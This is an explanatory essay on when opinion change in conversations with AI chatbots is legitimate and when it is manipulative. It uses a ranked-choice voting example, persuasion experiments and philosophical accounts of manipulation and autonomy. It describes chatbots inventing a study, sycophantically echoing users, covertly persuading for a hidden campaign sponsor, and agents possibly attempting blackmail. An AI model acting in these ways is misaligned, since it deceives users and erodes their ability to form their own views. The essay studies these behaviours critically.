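# Legitimate and manipulative opinion change in conversations with AI

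## The question and why it arises with chatbots

A chatbot, or conversational AI, answers users in dialogue using a large language model, a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text. People ask chatbots political and moral questions as well as practical ones, and some change their opinion during the conversation. Researchers usually measure this change by asking for a rating before and after. Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about when such a change is legitimate and when it results from manipulation. On one family of views, legitimacy depends only on how the change came about, regardless of which opinion the person ends up holding.

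### One conversation in five versions

Suppose a state is about to hold a referendum on ranked-choice voting, and a user there has no settled view on it. Under this system, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until somebody has a majority. The user talks to a chatbot about the proposal for ten minutes and comes away in favour, having moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour).

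In the *balanced* version, the chatbot explains the count and then gives the main arguments on each side. Voters can back a minor candidate with less fear of helping the one they like least. But the ballot is harder to fill in, the count can take longer, and a ballot that ranks only a few candidates may not count in the final round. The user thinks it over and decides that the freedom to back a minor candidate outweighs these drawbacks.

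Every sentence in the *one-sided but true* version is true and favours the reform. The user never hears about ballots that drop out and does not know to ask about them.

In the *partly invented* version, the chatbot's evidence includes a made-up study showing that turnout rose by a fifth in cities that made the switch. This can happen without anyone planning it, because language models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones.

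In the *agreeable* version, the user remarks in passing that the system sounds fairer, and the chatbot agrees, praises the thought and builds on it. If the user had said the system sounded complicated, the same chatbot would have built on that instead, and the user would have left opposed to the system. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

In the *sponsored* version, a committee campaigning for a yes vote has paid for the chatbot and instructed it to win support. The user thinks it is a neutral assistant, and its replies might match those of the balanced version word for word. Political campaigns already do something close to this. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), American campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections used AI agents to text voters, working from material the campaigns supplied, and most states do not require that voters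 be told they are texting with an AI. Unlike the sponsored chatbot, the agent that CBS tried did name its campaign.

A survey before and after would record the same two points in all five versions.

### Two simple standards and a third

A rule that chatbots must leave users' opinions unchanged would be simple, but all five versions would break it, including the balanced one. Even a bare explanation of how officials count the ballots would break it, because some people change their minds once they understand the count. A practical problem, raised by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, is that if developers rewarded models for keeping users' views the same, the models might prevent users from changing their minds even when the users wanted to. There is also no uninfluenced opinion for the rule to protect. McKenna, in *Sophistry on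 Steroids?*, a draft paper on persuasive AI, observes that most people cannot work out most issues without help. Someone who does not get arguments from a chatbot will get them from other people, some better informed than the chatbot and some worse.

Another rule would allow influence as long as it leads towards the right answer, but the right answer on ranked-choice voting is what the referendum is about. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what elections are for. A voter who values a quick, simple count and one who values the freedom to back a minor candidate could agree on every fact and still vote differently. A developer that built an answer into its chatbot would be taking a side. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, note that people on the political left and right each fear that the other side will gain influence through the leanings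 of particular models.

Judging opinion change only by its direction has more appeal where the facts are settled. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that three-turn conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the experiment as an example of arguably beneficial persuasion, and few people would object to the direction of the change. But by that standard, the same change would be just as acceptable if the chatbot had used forged documents, and a participant who found out would have good reason to feel cheated.

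Hewitt and colleagues propose judging the process instead. By this procedural standard, an opinion change is legitimate if it came about in the right way, whatever opinion results. People who will vote differently in the referendum can still agree on how a chatbot should talk to voters about it. Hewitt and colleagues take as their model the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens studies and discusses a question between two surveys.

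A drawback of this standard is that a fair process can end in a false belief. Suppose ranked-choice voting would make elections in the user's state worse by the user's own criteria, for reasons nobody has yet documented. The balanced conversation would still pass, and the partly invented one would fail even if the user were right to want the reform. Similarly, a jury can convict an innocent defendant in a fair trial. Someone who accepts the procedural standard can still tell the user that ranked-choice voting is a mistake, but if the conversation was balanced, they cannot say that the chatbot manipulated the user into supporting it.

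The procedural standard still depends on some questions of substance. Objecting to an invented study requires establishing that it does not exist, and calling a conversation balanced requires deciding which positions deserved a place in it. People therefore have to agree on some facts and on which views are worth hearing. This is much less than agreeing on how to vote, but it may still be hard.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

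In experiments, *persuasion* usually means any shift of opinion that a message or conversation produces. Philosophers tend to use the word more narrowly. McKenna, following the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, takes it to mean influence on attitudes or behaviour without coercion, force or manipulation, and adds that the persuader must intend it.

*Rational persuasion* is persuasion by reasons and evidence that the listener can assess. McKenna borrows a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024), with four conditions:

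- A brings it about that B adopts an attitude
- A does so only by giving B reasons for it
- B adopts it because B recognises some of those reasons
- A intends all of this.

If somebody intends the result, the one-sided conversation appears to meet all four conditions. The user heard true reasons, and those reasons changed their mind. So either rational persuasion can be unfair, or the definition needs a further condition about the reasons that A leaves out.

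The condition about intention raises a different problem. A chatbot may have no intentions, so McKenna looks instead at the intentions of the people who deploy it. This works for the sponsored chatbot, whose client wants votes, but not for the agreeable one. The user came to favour ranked-choice voting because of the conversation, though nobody at the company that built the chatbot wanted that. "Opinion change" is therefore the safer term for what needs judging, because it implies nothing about anyone's aims.

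*Coercion* works through force or threats, as when an employer tells staff to vote yes or lose their jobs. Threats change what people do more easily than what they think, and a chatbot has little to threaten people with if it can only write text and they can close the window. That may change with AI agents, which can also take actions. Bengio and colleagues mention that such agents could attempt blackmail.

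*Manipulation* is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that most people think is wrong. Definitions differ beyond that. Bengio and colleagues describe it as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that manipulation deceives people instead of giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, as persuasion does. The two definitions may classify the one-sided conversation differently. The user did not fully understand what was going on, but the conversation contained no falsehood, so it is not obviously deceptive.

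In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers "disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence". The report drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but it does not settle the disagreement. Its chapter on manipulation therefore also covers persuasion that some readers would regard as neutral or even beneficial.

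### How far chatbots move opinion

This would matter less if chatbots rarely changed people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading models against skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. A web application then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The two exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the opinion shifts reported below are differences from that group.

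The researchers instructed the models to persuade by supplying information. The strongest human participants were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers let them choose the policy stances, gave them about eight hours of paid research time, and offered a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
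|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and delayed its replies by about a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, the models averaged 294 words per reply and about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 claims under the limits.

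Accuracy seems to have made little difference. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction) better than the number of accurate claims did (0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers did not assign falsehoods at random, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that a user in the partly invented conversation would often think it was honest.

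The conversations also changed how much people gave to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of this influence wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect on giving.

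Voters choosing between presidential candidates moved less. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report on a study in *Nature* whose chatbots argued for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. About one in ten voters in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate. CBS News reports that in American conversations about policy, Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Harris shifted nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to one arguing for Trump shifted 2.3 points. These participants knew they were talking to an AI.

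In all of these experiments, as in the sponsored version, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people. Hewitt and colleagues asked Americans to discuss policy proposals, such as ranked-choice voting, with six popular models that had no such instructions. About 44% of those who did so said the conversation had changed their views, although the measured shifts were modest compared with those in studies that instruct a model to persuade.

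Simon doubts that laboratory results will carry over to real campaigns, and so does Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. People in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, but persuaders outside the laboratory must first get people's attention. Tadepalli points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and that polls still underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because polling errors have many causes and an advertisement is not a conversation. Reply rates are better evidence. CBS News reports that a congressional campaign in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts through an AI agent and that about 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a conversation with it.

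Anyone who writes to strangers faces that obstacle, but it does not arise with the user in the ranked-choice case, who opened the chatbot and asked. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Some of those conversations are about politics.

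## What makes an influence manipulative

Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview is trying to influence the interviewer without using force or giving reasons, but few people would call that manipulation. A definition therefore has to distinguish manipulative influences from others that are neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Philosophers have proposed many definitions since the late 1970s, but none has won general agreement.

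*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) uses an example to illustrate why manipulation is hard to define. Irving wants Tonya to do something she does not plan to do, and he has already tried giving her reasons. He might now exaggerate the advantages, charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will reject her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, but some are tricks and others are pressure, and most definitions fit one kind better than the other.

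*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) points out that people also use "manipulation" for changing someone's situation, as when a party redraws electoral districts in its own favour, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind. A chatbot that can only write text has to change people's minds to have an effect, so the definitions that matter here concern influence on a person's state of mind.

### Bypassing reason

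On the simplest account, manipulation changes what people think or do without going through their capacity to reason. Flashing the words "Drink Coke" too briefly for viewers to notice would clearly be manipulation if it still made them go out and buy one. Subliminal advertising probably does not work that well, and hardly anything else bypasses reason completely. Tonya can think about what Irving is saying or doing in each of his tactics, so none of them would count as manipulation under a definition that required a complete bypass.

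Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives the example of Jones, a candidate for president of the United States who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones very much doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true, but he regularly quotes Scripture at public appearances, and some religious conservatives vote for him because of it.

These voters are reasoning. They take the quotations as evidence that Jones is like them, which, given their beliefs and values, is a reason to vote for him. Jones needs them to draw that conclusion, so his method works only through the capacity that, on this account, manipulation must bypass. If he manipulates these voters, the account is false. Someone could reply that Jones only deceives them, but many philosophers treat deception as a form of manipulation, and a definition that left it out would miss most of what people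 complain about. The same problem arises in the partly invented conversation about ranked-choice voting, where the user may reason well from a study that does not exist.

A looser version of the account requires only that the influence be non-rational. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But graphic pictures of the harm smoking does appeal to the feelings of smokers who already know the facts, and a parent who asks a child "How would you like it if somebody did that to you?" also appeals to feeling. Neither is obviously manipulative. Defenders could widen "reason" to include emotions that suit the situation, but they would then have to distinguish manipulative emotional appeals from other ones, which the definition was meant to do.

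### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers misdirection, deception and framing effects. As an example of framing, some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to work against reason, since people cannot assess an influence they have not noticed.

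*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on belief change in manipulative chatbot dialogues, describes manipulation as covertly steering users towards a goal they do not know about, never agreed to and could not be expected to guess. It draws on Noggle for the idea of covert influence that bypasses reason, although Noggle gives counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be covert.

His counterexamples include nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Parents whose teenager nags them for a new phone know what the teenager is doing and why, but may still give in. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) note in *Online manipulation* that people can recognise a guilt trip, feel guilty anyway and act on the guilt.

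Jongepier and Klenk also suggest replies. A defender could classify open pressure of this kind as coercion, which is plausible if coercion and manipulation differ only in degree. Or the definition could require only that the manipulator tries to hide the influence, whether or not the attempt succeeds. They also distinguish knowing about an influence in general from being aware of it in the moment. This last reply suits chatbots well, because a user may have read that chatbots tend to agree with people and still fail to notice when one agrees with them.

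Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulation requires hidden intentions rather than hidden influence, because manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This account fits the sponsored conversation better, because the user sees every argument the chatbot gives but does not see that a campaign wants a yes vote. It does not cover the teenager, who nags openly and does not hide the intention behind it.

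### Interfering with a person's response to reasons

Other philosophers agree that manipulation conflicts with reason but do not think it has to bypass reason. Gorin (2018) wrote that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". According to Massimo Renzo (2025), manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulation of this kind depends on the other person's reasoning and exploits it.

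One of Gorin's earlier examples shows how this can happen without any false statement. Ms Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, insists on a treatment for a curable condition that does not threaten her life. Her doctor thinks the treatment futile and does not intend to provide it, but he does not want to upset her. So he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky. Given how much she values any chance of better health, her own reasons favoured the treatment, and the doctor bypassed them by exploiting a bias she already had.

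It is hard to say which reasons count. They might be the reasons a person has in light of their own beliefs and goals. Gorin tests this idea with the case of Jacques, who believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will end his life, and Jacques does. James seems to have manipulated him, yet Jacques reasoned correctly from his own beliefs. The reasons might instead be those that really exist, whatever the person believes. That would explain why James's influence seems manipulative, but not why a politician also seems manipulative when she wins votes with sound arguments that she cares about only because they work.

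The two readings can also give different results for the user deciding about ranked-choice voting. A chatbot that leaves out the drawbacks interferes with the user's response to reasons they have never heard. A definition that counted only the reasons the user already had in mind would not cover this.

### Trickery

According to Noggle's 1996 account, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to each. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by filling him with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

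Because the account covers emotions, it includes cases that a definition based on deception would miss. The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. As Noggle says, it is hard to find anything deceptive in the appeal to fear, though many people treat the advertisement as a classic case of manipulation. Under the 1996 account, its makers were manipulating viewers if they thought the fear was excessive.

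Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards, so someone who stirs up a fear they think appropriate is not manipulating anyone, just as someone who says what they believe to be true is not lying. Claudia Mills (1995) likewise describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which sincere people can manipulate others into sharing their own mistakes. Anne Barnhill (2014) adds that the target must fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically or probably not in their self-interest. Jongepier and Klenk object that some nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, seem manipulative even though they serve the interests of the people they influence.

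Peer pressure is harder for all these versions to explain. Suppose some teenagers make it clear to a friend that they will drop him if he doesn't smoke. He is right to believe them, and his fear of losing his friends is reasonable. Nobody has tricked him into a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, but people still call this manipulation.

*Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Klenk, adds the example of a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants the pupils to eat better and does not want them to choose badly. If they choose without thinking, that is at most a side effect. Klenk considers this manipulation, though not everybody would, and concludes that the trickery account wrongly describes a side effect of manipulation as its aim.

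### Pressure, mistakes and clusters

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is unconvinced but finds it awkward to resist, and agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. This pressure is not coercion, because the patient could refuse without overwhelming difficulty.

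Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail all fit this description, but Iago does not, since he puts no pressure on Othello. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through pressure. None of the five ranked-choice chatbots applies pressure, but a chatbot that turned cold whenever the user mentioned a drawback would.

In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which roughly means trickery or pressure. This covers nearly all the examples but doesn't explain why people use one word for such different things. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure leads them to choose against their own better judgement (*akratically*), like parents who buy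 a phone just to stop their child's nagging even though they think they shouldn't.

In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) doubts that manipulative pressure works this way. The case of the doctor's patient shows a reason for doubt. The patient might think it over and decide that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking a pill for. That would not be weakness of will, and it might not be a mistake at all, but the doctor would still have used pressure to get the patient to agree.

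Cohen argues that the search for a single definition has failed because manipulation is a *cluster concept*. Several features count towards calling an influence manipulative, and none of them is necessary. His features are:

- an intention to influence someone as one would operate a mechanism
- getting into the person's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- lack of transparency
- unwanted effects on the person
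- departure from what people would expect in the situation.

Iago and the nagging teenager can then both be manipulators although they have little in common. But no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence, and two people could agree about every feature of a conversation and still disagree about whether it was manipulative. Manipulation can still be studied. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that geologists study mountains even though no exact conditions make something a mountain. Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics it often matters less to agree on a definition than to find the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. The complaint about the one-sided chatbot is that it leaves out drawbacks, and people can discuss whether that is acceptable without first agreeing on what manipulation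 is.

### Why manipulation is wrong when it is

A common view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always some moral reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, few philosophers would say that an interrogator acts wrongly on balance if he manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. On a weaker view, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and sometimes it does not apply at all, as with a feint in football.

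Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is inherently or even typically bad. He thinks it helps social interactions go smoothly. In his sense of the word, someone who quietly puts a nervous guest at ease by non-rational means is manipulating the guest, but doing no harm. He reaches this view partly because he uses the word so broadly. Even people who accept his usage need to know what makes some manipulation bad.

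Harm explains many objections to manipulation. Iago ruins Othello, and dishonest campaigns can damage a democracy. But people also object to manipulation that benefits its target. If harm were the only objection, showing that manipulative nudges make people better off would settle the argument about them.

Philosophers' most common explanation is *autonomy*, a person's ability to govern their own decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this explanation with another story about Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to return. Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her another way. A defender of the autonomy explanation can answer that he interfered with her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run, which would explain both reactions.

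Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulators do not take away a person's ability to choose, and usually rely on the person to make a choice. She also denied that autonomous people would rationally reject all manipulation. People value courtship, for example, though it often involves a good deal of manipulation.

One reply is that autonomy involves more than making a choice. People with false information are less able to achieve their chosen ends, even if their values and ability to reason are intact. The user who wants higher turnout and votes yes because of an invented study has made a choice, but it may not serve that aim. As for courtship, the manipulation that an autonomous person would welcome may not be wrongful. Both replies depend on what autonomy requires, and some philosophers think it requires that people can approve of their motives on reflection.

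A third explanation is that manipulators *treat people as things*. In Mills's words, a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Renzo thinks manipulation is an especially clear violation, because the manipulator uses a person's own ability to reason and act for the manipulator's ends. He thinks this is true even when the manipulation is for the person's own good, because the manipulator still imposes an end that the person should have been free to pursue or not. The explanation needs some care, because a very intellectual reading of Kant would make any appeal to emotion disrespectful.

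Sophie Gibert (2023) rejects all such explanations. In her view, the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". Manipulating someone by lying, for example, might be wrong because it infringes their right not to be lied to. Her view would make the dispute over definitions much less important, but its defenders have to identify a right infringed in each case of wrongful manipulation and give independent grounds for believing in that right. The one-sided chatbot is a hard case. If users have no right to hear the drawbacks of ranked-choice voting, then on her view the chatbot has not wronged them. If the only argument for such a right is that the conversation seems unfair, the right cannot explain why the conversation is wrong.

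Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary. A doorstep campaigner does not owe voters the other side's case, but an adviser plausibly owes it to people who consult them to understand the question. Many people use chatbots in that way.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

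Nearly all these definitions mention what the manipulator intends. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a general requirement, that the manipulator be an agent that can form intentions, from a specific one, that the manipulator intend something in particular. Noggle's 1996 account includes a specific requirement because it defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's state of mind fall short of certain ideals. Nobody made such an attempt in the partly invented and agreeable conversations.

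Human cases give some grounds for relaxing the specific requirement. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how, and may be unaware of having this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be their purpose, though Joan does not consciously intend it. Small children also manipulate people before they can form complicated plans. But Joan and the children all want something, so these cases are weak evidence that something without wants could manipulate.

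Whether chatbots have wants or intentions is disputed. On several philosophical theories, forming an intention takes more than having an objective, because the agent must commit itself to certain actions and outcomes. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), chatbots may well lack the ordinary desires and intentions behind human speech. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an alternative from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals. One can predict what the agreeable chatbot will write by supposing that it wants to please the user. It is less clear that the chatbot is a manipulator just because this supposition is useful.

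The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler system that raises the same problem. An algorithm tests different content, notifications and layouts on an online platform's users and keeps whatever makes them more likely to vote for a certain candidate. It may well end up using techniques that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, but nobody did. Philosophers and AI researchers have given several answers to this problem.

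*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour; it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it does so in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Unlike a definition by Susser and colleagues that the paper quotes, this one doesn't include intention, so researchers can look for manipulation in what a chatbot writes. But a chatbot that repeats a wrong figure from a normally reliable source also misrepresents information and may well make the user's decision worse, and most people would call that an error, not manipulation.

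**Manipulation needs intent.** On this view, only people manipulate, and a chatbot is at most their tool. If anyone manipulates the user of the sponsored chatbot, it is the campaign committee, and nobody manipulates the user of the agreeable chatbot. Klenk objects in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) that unintended manipulation by AI systems may be a much greater threat than deliberate misuse, and that a definition requiring an intention to trick excludes it. A defender can reply that an influence may be dangerous, and worth regulating, without being manipulative.

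Sven Nyholm proposes calling the influence "manipulation-like", which reserves "manipulation" for agents while acknowledging that technology can do something very similar. His proposal leaves open how much of the moral objection to manipulation applies to technology. The objections about harm and autonomy easily apply, because they depend on what happens to the user. The objection about treating people as things does not, unless it applies to the people who built or deployed the system.

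**Manipulation is indifference to reasons.** Klenk defines manipulators as people who choose a method of influence because it works, rather than because it reveals reasons to the other person. His test is whether they would have chosen a different method if this one had revealed no reasons. The teenagers who want their friend to smoke and the cafeteria manager would both have kept the same method, so they count as manipulators. Avoiding manipulation does not take much goodwill on this account. Someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine need not care what happens to the people who read it.

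Klenk adds that the method must actually reveal reasons, and that failing either condition makes the influence manipulative. Taken literally, this would make a sincere speaker with a faulty source a manipulator, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of indifference.

For people, the test is about motives. But a system that cannot care about anything is indifferent to reasons in every conversation, including the balanced one, so applying the test to chatbots means asking what their replies depend on. The agreeable chatbot's replies depend on which way the user leans. A chatbot trained only to win users' approval would give reasons when users liked them and flattery when users liked that better. Klenk suggests that causal models could make such tests precise, but he does not carry out such a test.

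**The designer took too little care.** On this view, a chatbot manipulates users if its designers did not do enough to prevent it from influencing them in manipulative ways. The view has the advantage of identifying someone to hold responsible. But suppose two companies release chatbots that behave identically, and only one company tested its chatbot for sycophancy. Users would have the same conversations with either chatbot, but only the untested chatbot's users would count as manipulated. The view also requires a separate account of which influences are manipulative, since designers need to know what to prevent.

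Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes the practical problem as how to evaluate an influence when no identifiable human intention explains it. For a procedural standard, it helps to judge the opinion change separately from blame. Intentions matter a great deal in deciding whether to blame a company or a campaign, but less in deciding whether the user's new opinion came about legitimately, because an invented study misleads the user just as much when nobody planned it.

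### Four accounts and five conversations

The table below applies four of the accounts to the ranked-choice conversations. It leaves out the hidden-influence account's condition that somebody intends the influence, and it bases the indifference verdicts on what the chatbot's replies depend on. The balanced conversation is not manipulative under any of the four, at least if the chatbot's design favours giving reasons. The accounts disagree most plainly about the partly invented and agreeable conversations. Under Noggle's 1996 account these are not manipulative, because nobody attempted manipulation, while under his 2025 account the answer depends on whether the user makes a mistake. The sponsored conversation may have the same text as the balanced one, so any judgment that it is manipulative has to rest on facts outside the transcript.

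| Conversation | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Trickery (Noggle 1996) | Induced mistake (Noggle 2025) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No | No, if the design favours giving reasons |
| One-sided but true | Yes, unless the user could easily spot the gap | Only if somebody meant to mislead | Yes, if the user overrates the reform as a result | Yes, if the design selects arguments for effect |
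| Partly invented | Yes, unless the user could easily check the study | No | Yes | Yes, because a made-up study reveals no reason |
| Agreeable | Yes, unless the user could easily notice the pattern | No | Yes, if the user becomes overconfident | Yes |
| Sponsored | Unclear: the arguments are open but the client is hidden | Yes, if the committee wants the user to think the chatbot neutral | Yes, if misplaced trust caused the change | Yes, if the committee would have used anything that won votes |

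## What it means for a user to endorse a change of mind

Another way to judge an opinion change is by the user's *endorsement*, meaning their approval, on reflection, of both the change and how it came about. If a user who moved from 5 to 7 on ranked-choice voting stands by the move, outsiders seem to have little reason to object. If the user feels cheated, something has probably gone wrong, whether or not it counts as manipulation. This standard doesn't depend on which side of the referendum is right, and it leaves the judgement to the person whose opinion is at stake. Its main weakness is that a conversation can change how the user judges the conversation itself, as well as their opinion on voting.

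### The opinion, the reasons and the process

A user can endorse the new opinion, the reasons for it or the process that led to it, and can endorse one without the others. If the user in the partly invented conversation learns that the turnout study does not exist, they may still favour the reform because they value the freedom to back a minor candidate. They then endorse the opinion but give up one of the reasons and object to the process. A user who learns that a campaign sponsored the chatbot may object only to the process. A user may also think the balanced conversation was fair but go back to 5 the next day.

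People who rely on trust can also endorse an opinion without understanding the reasons for it. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes rational engagement as weighing reasons while appreciating how they support the belief. He contrasts this with "blunt deference", which a speaker invites by telling someone to believe X because of Y without expecting them to see why Y supports X. A user who favours ranked-choice voting because the chatbot seemed well informed may sincerely endorse the opinion yet be unable to say what supports it. This is not always a fault, since most people take a doctor's word about a drug. But the endorsement is then only as good as the grounds for trust, and the user of the sponsored chatbot was wrong about those grounds.

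The survey question "Do you stand by your new view?" measures only whether users approve of their new opinion, while a procedural standard requires that they approve of the process that led to it. Users often can't judge that process well, because they saw only the part of the chatbot's role that appeared on the screen.

### Approval on reflection

The theories behind endorsement come from work on free will and autonomy. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, from second-order desires about which first-order desires to have or act on. Rostbøll describes the addicts Frankfurt used to illustrate the difference. The unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want that desire to move him, and regards it as a force other than his own, while the wanton addict does not care which of his desires moves him. For Frankfurt, people act of their own free will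 when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers adopted his idea as a model of autonomy, and Gerald Dworkin developed a version of it. On this model, autonomous people identify with the desires they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), revised in 2025, points out that "identify" is ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging a desire as one's own, people can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strict, because everyone has traits that are authentically theirs but that they do not fully approve of. Partly because of such objections, Dworkin dropped the identification requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his revised view requires,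 among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

John Christman thinks a mere capacity is too weak, because people might never use it and might reject some of their own traits if they did. He also thinks a person's history matters. His example in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* is a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, she is not autonomous with respect to it. More generally, Christman holds that people are autonomous with respect to an attitude only if learning how it developed would not alienate them from it. By alienation he means feeling constricted by the attitude as though by an outside force, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects.

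Endorsement in this sense requires less than wholehearted approval, since someone can have mixed feelings about an opinion without wanting to be rid of it. According to a review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, alienation combines judgement and feeling across a variety of situations, in light of the person's life story. A single on-screen question just after a conversation would therefore be a poor test of alienation.

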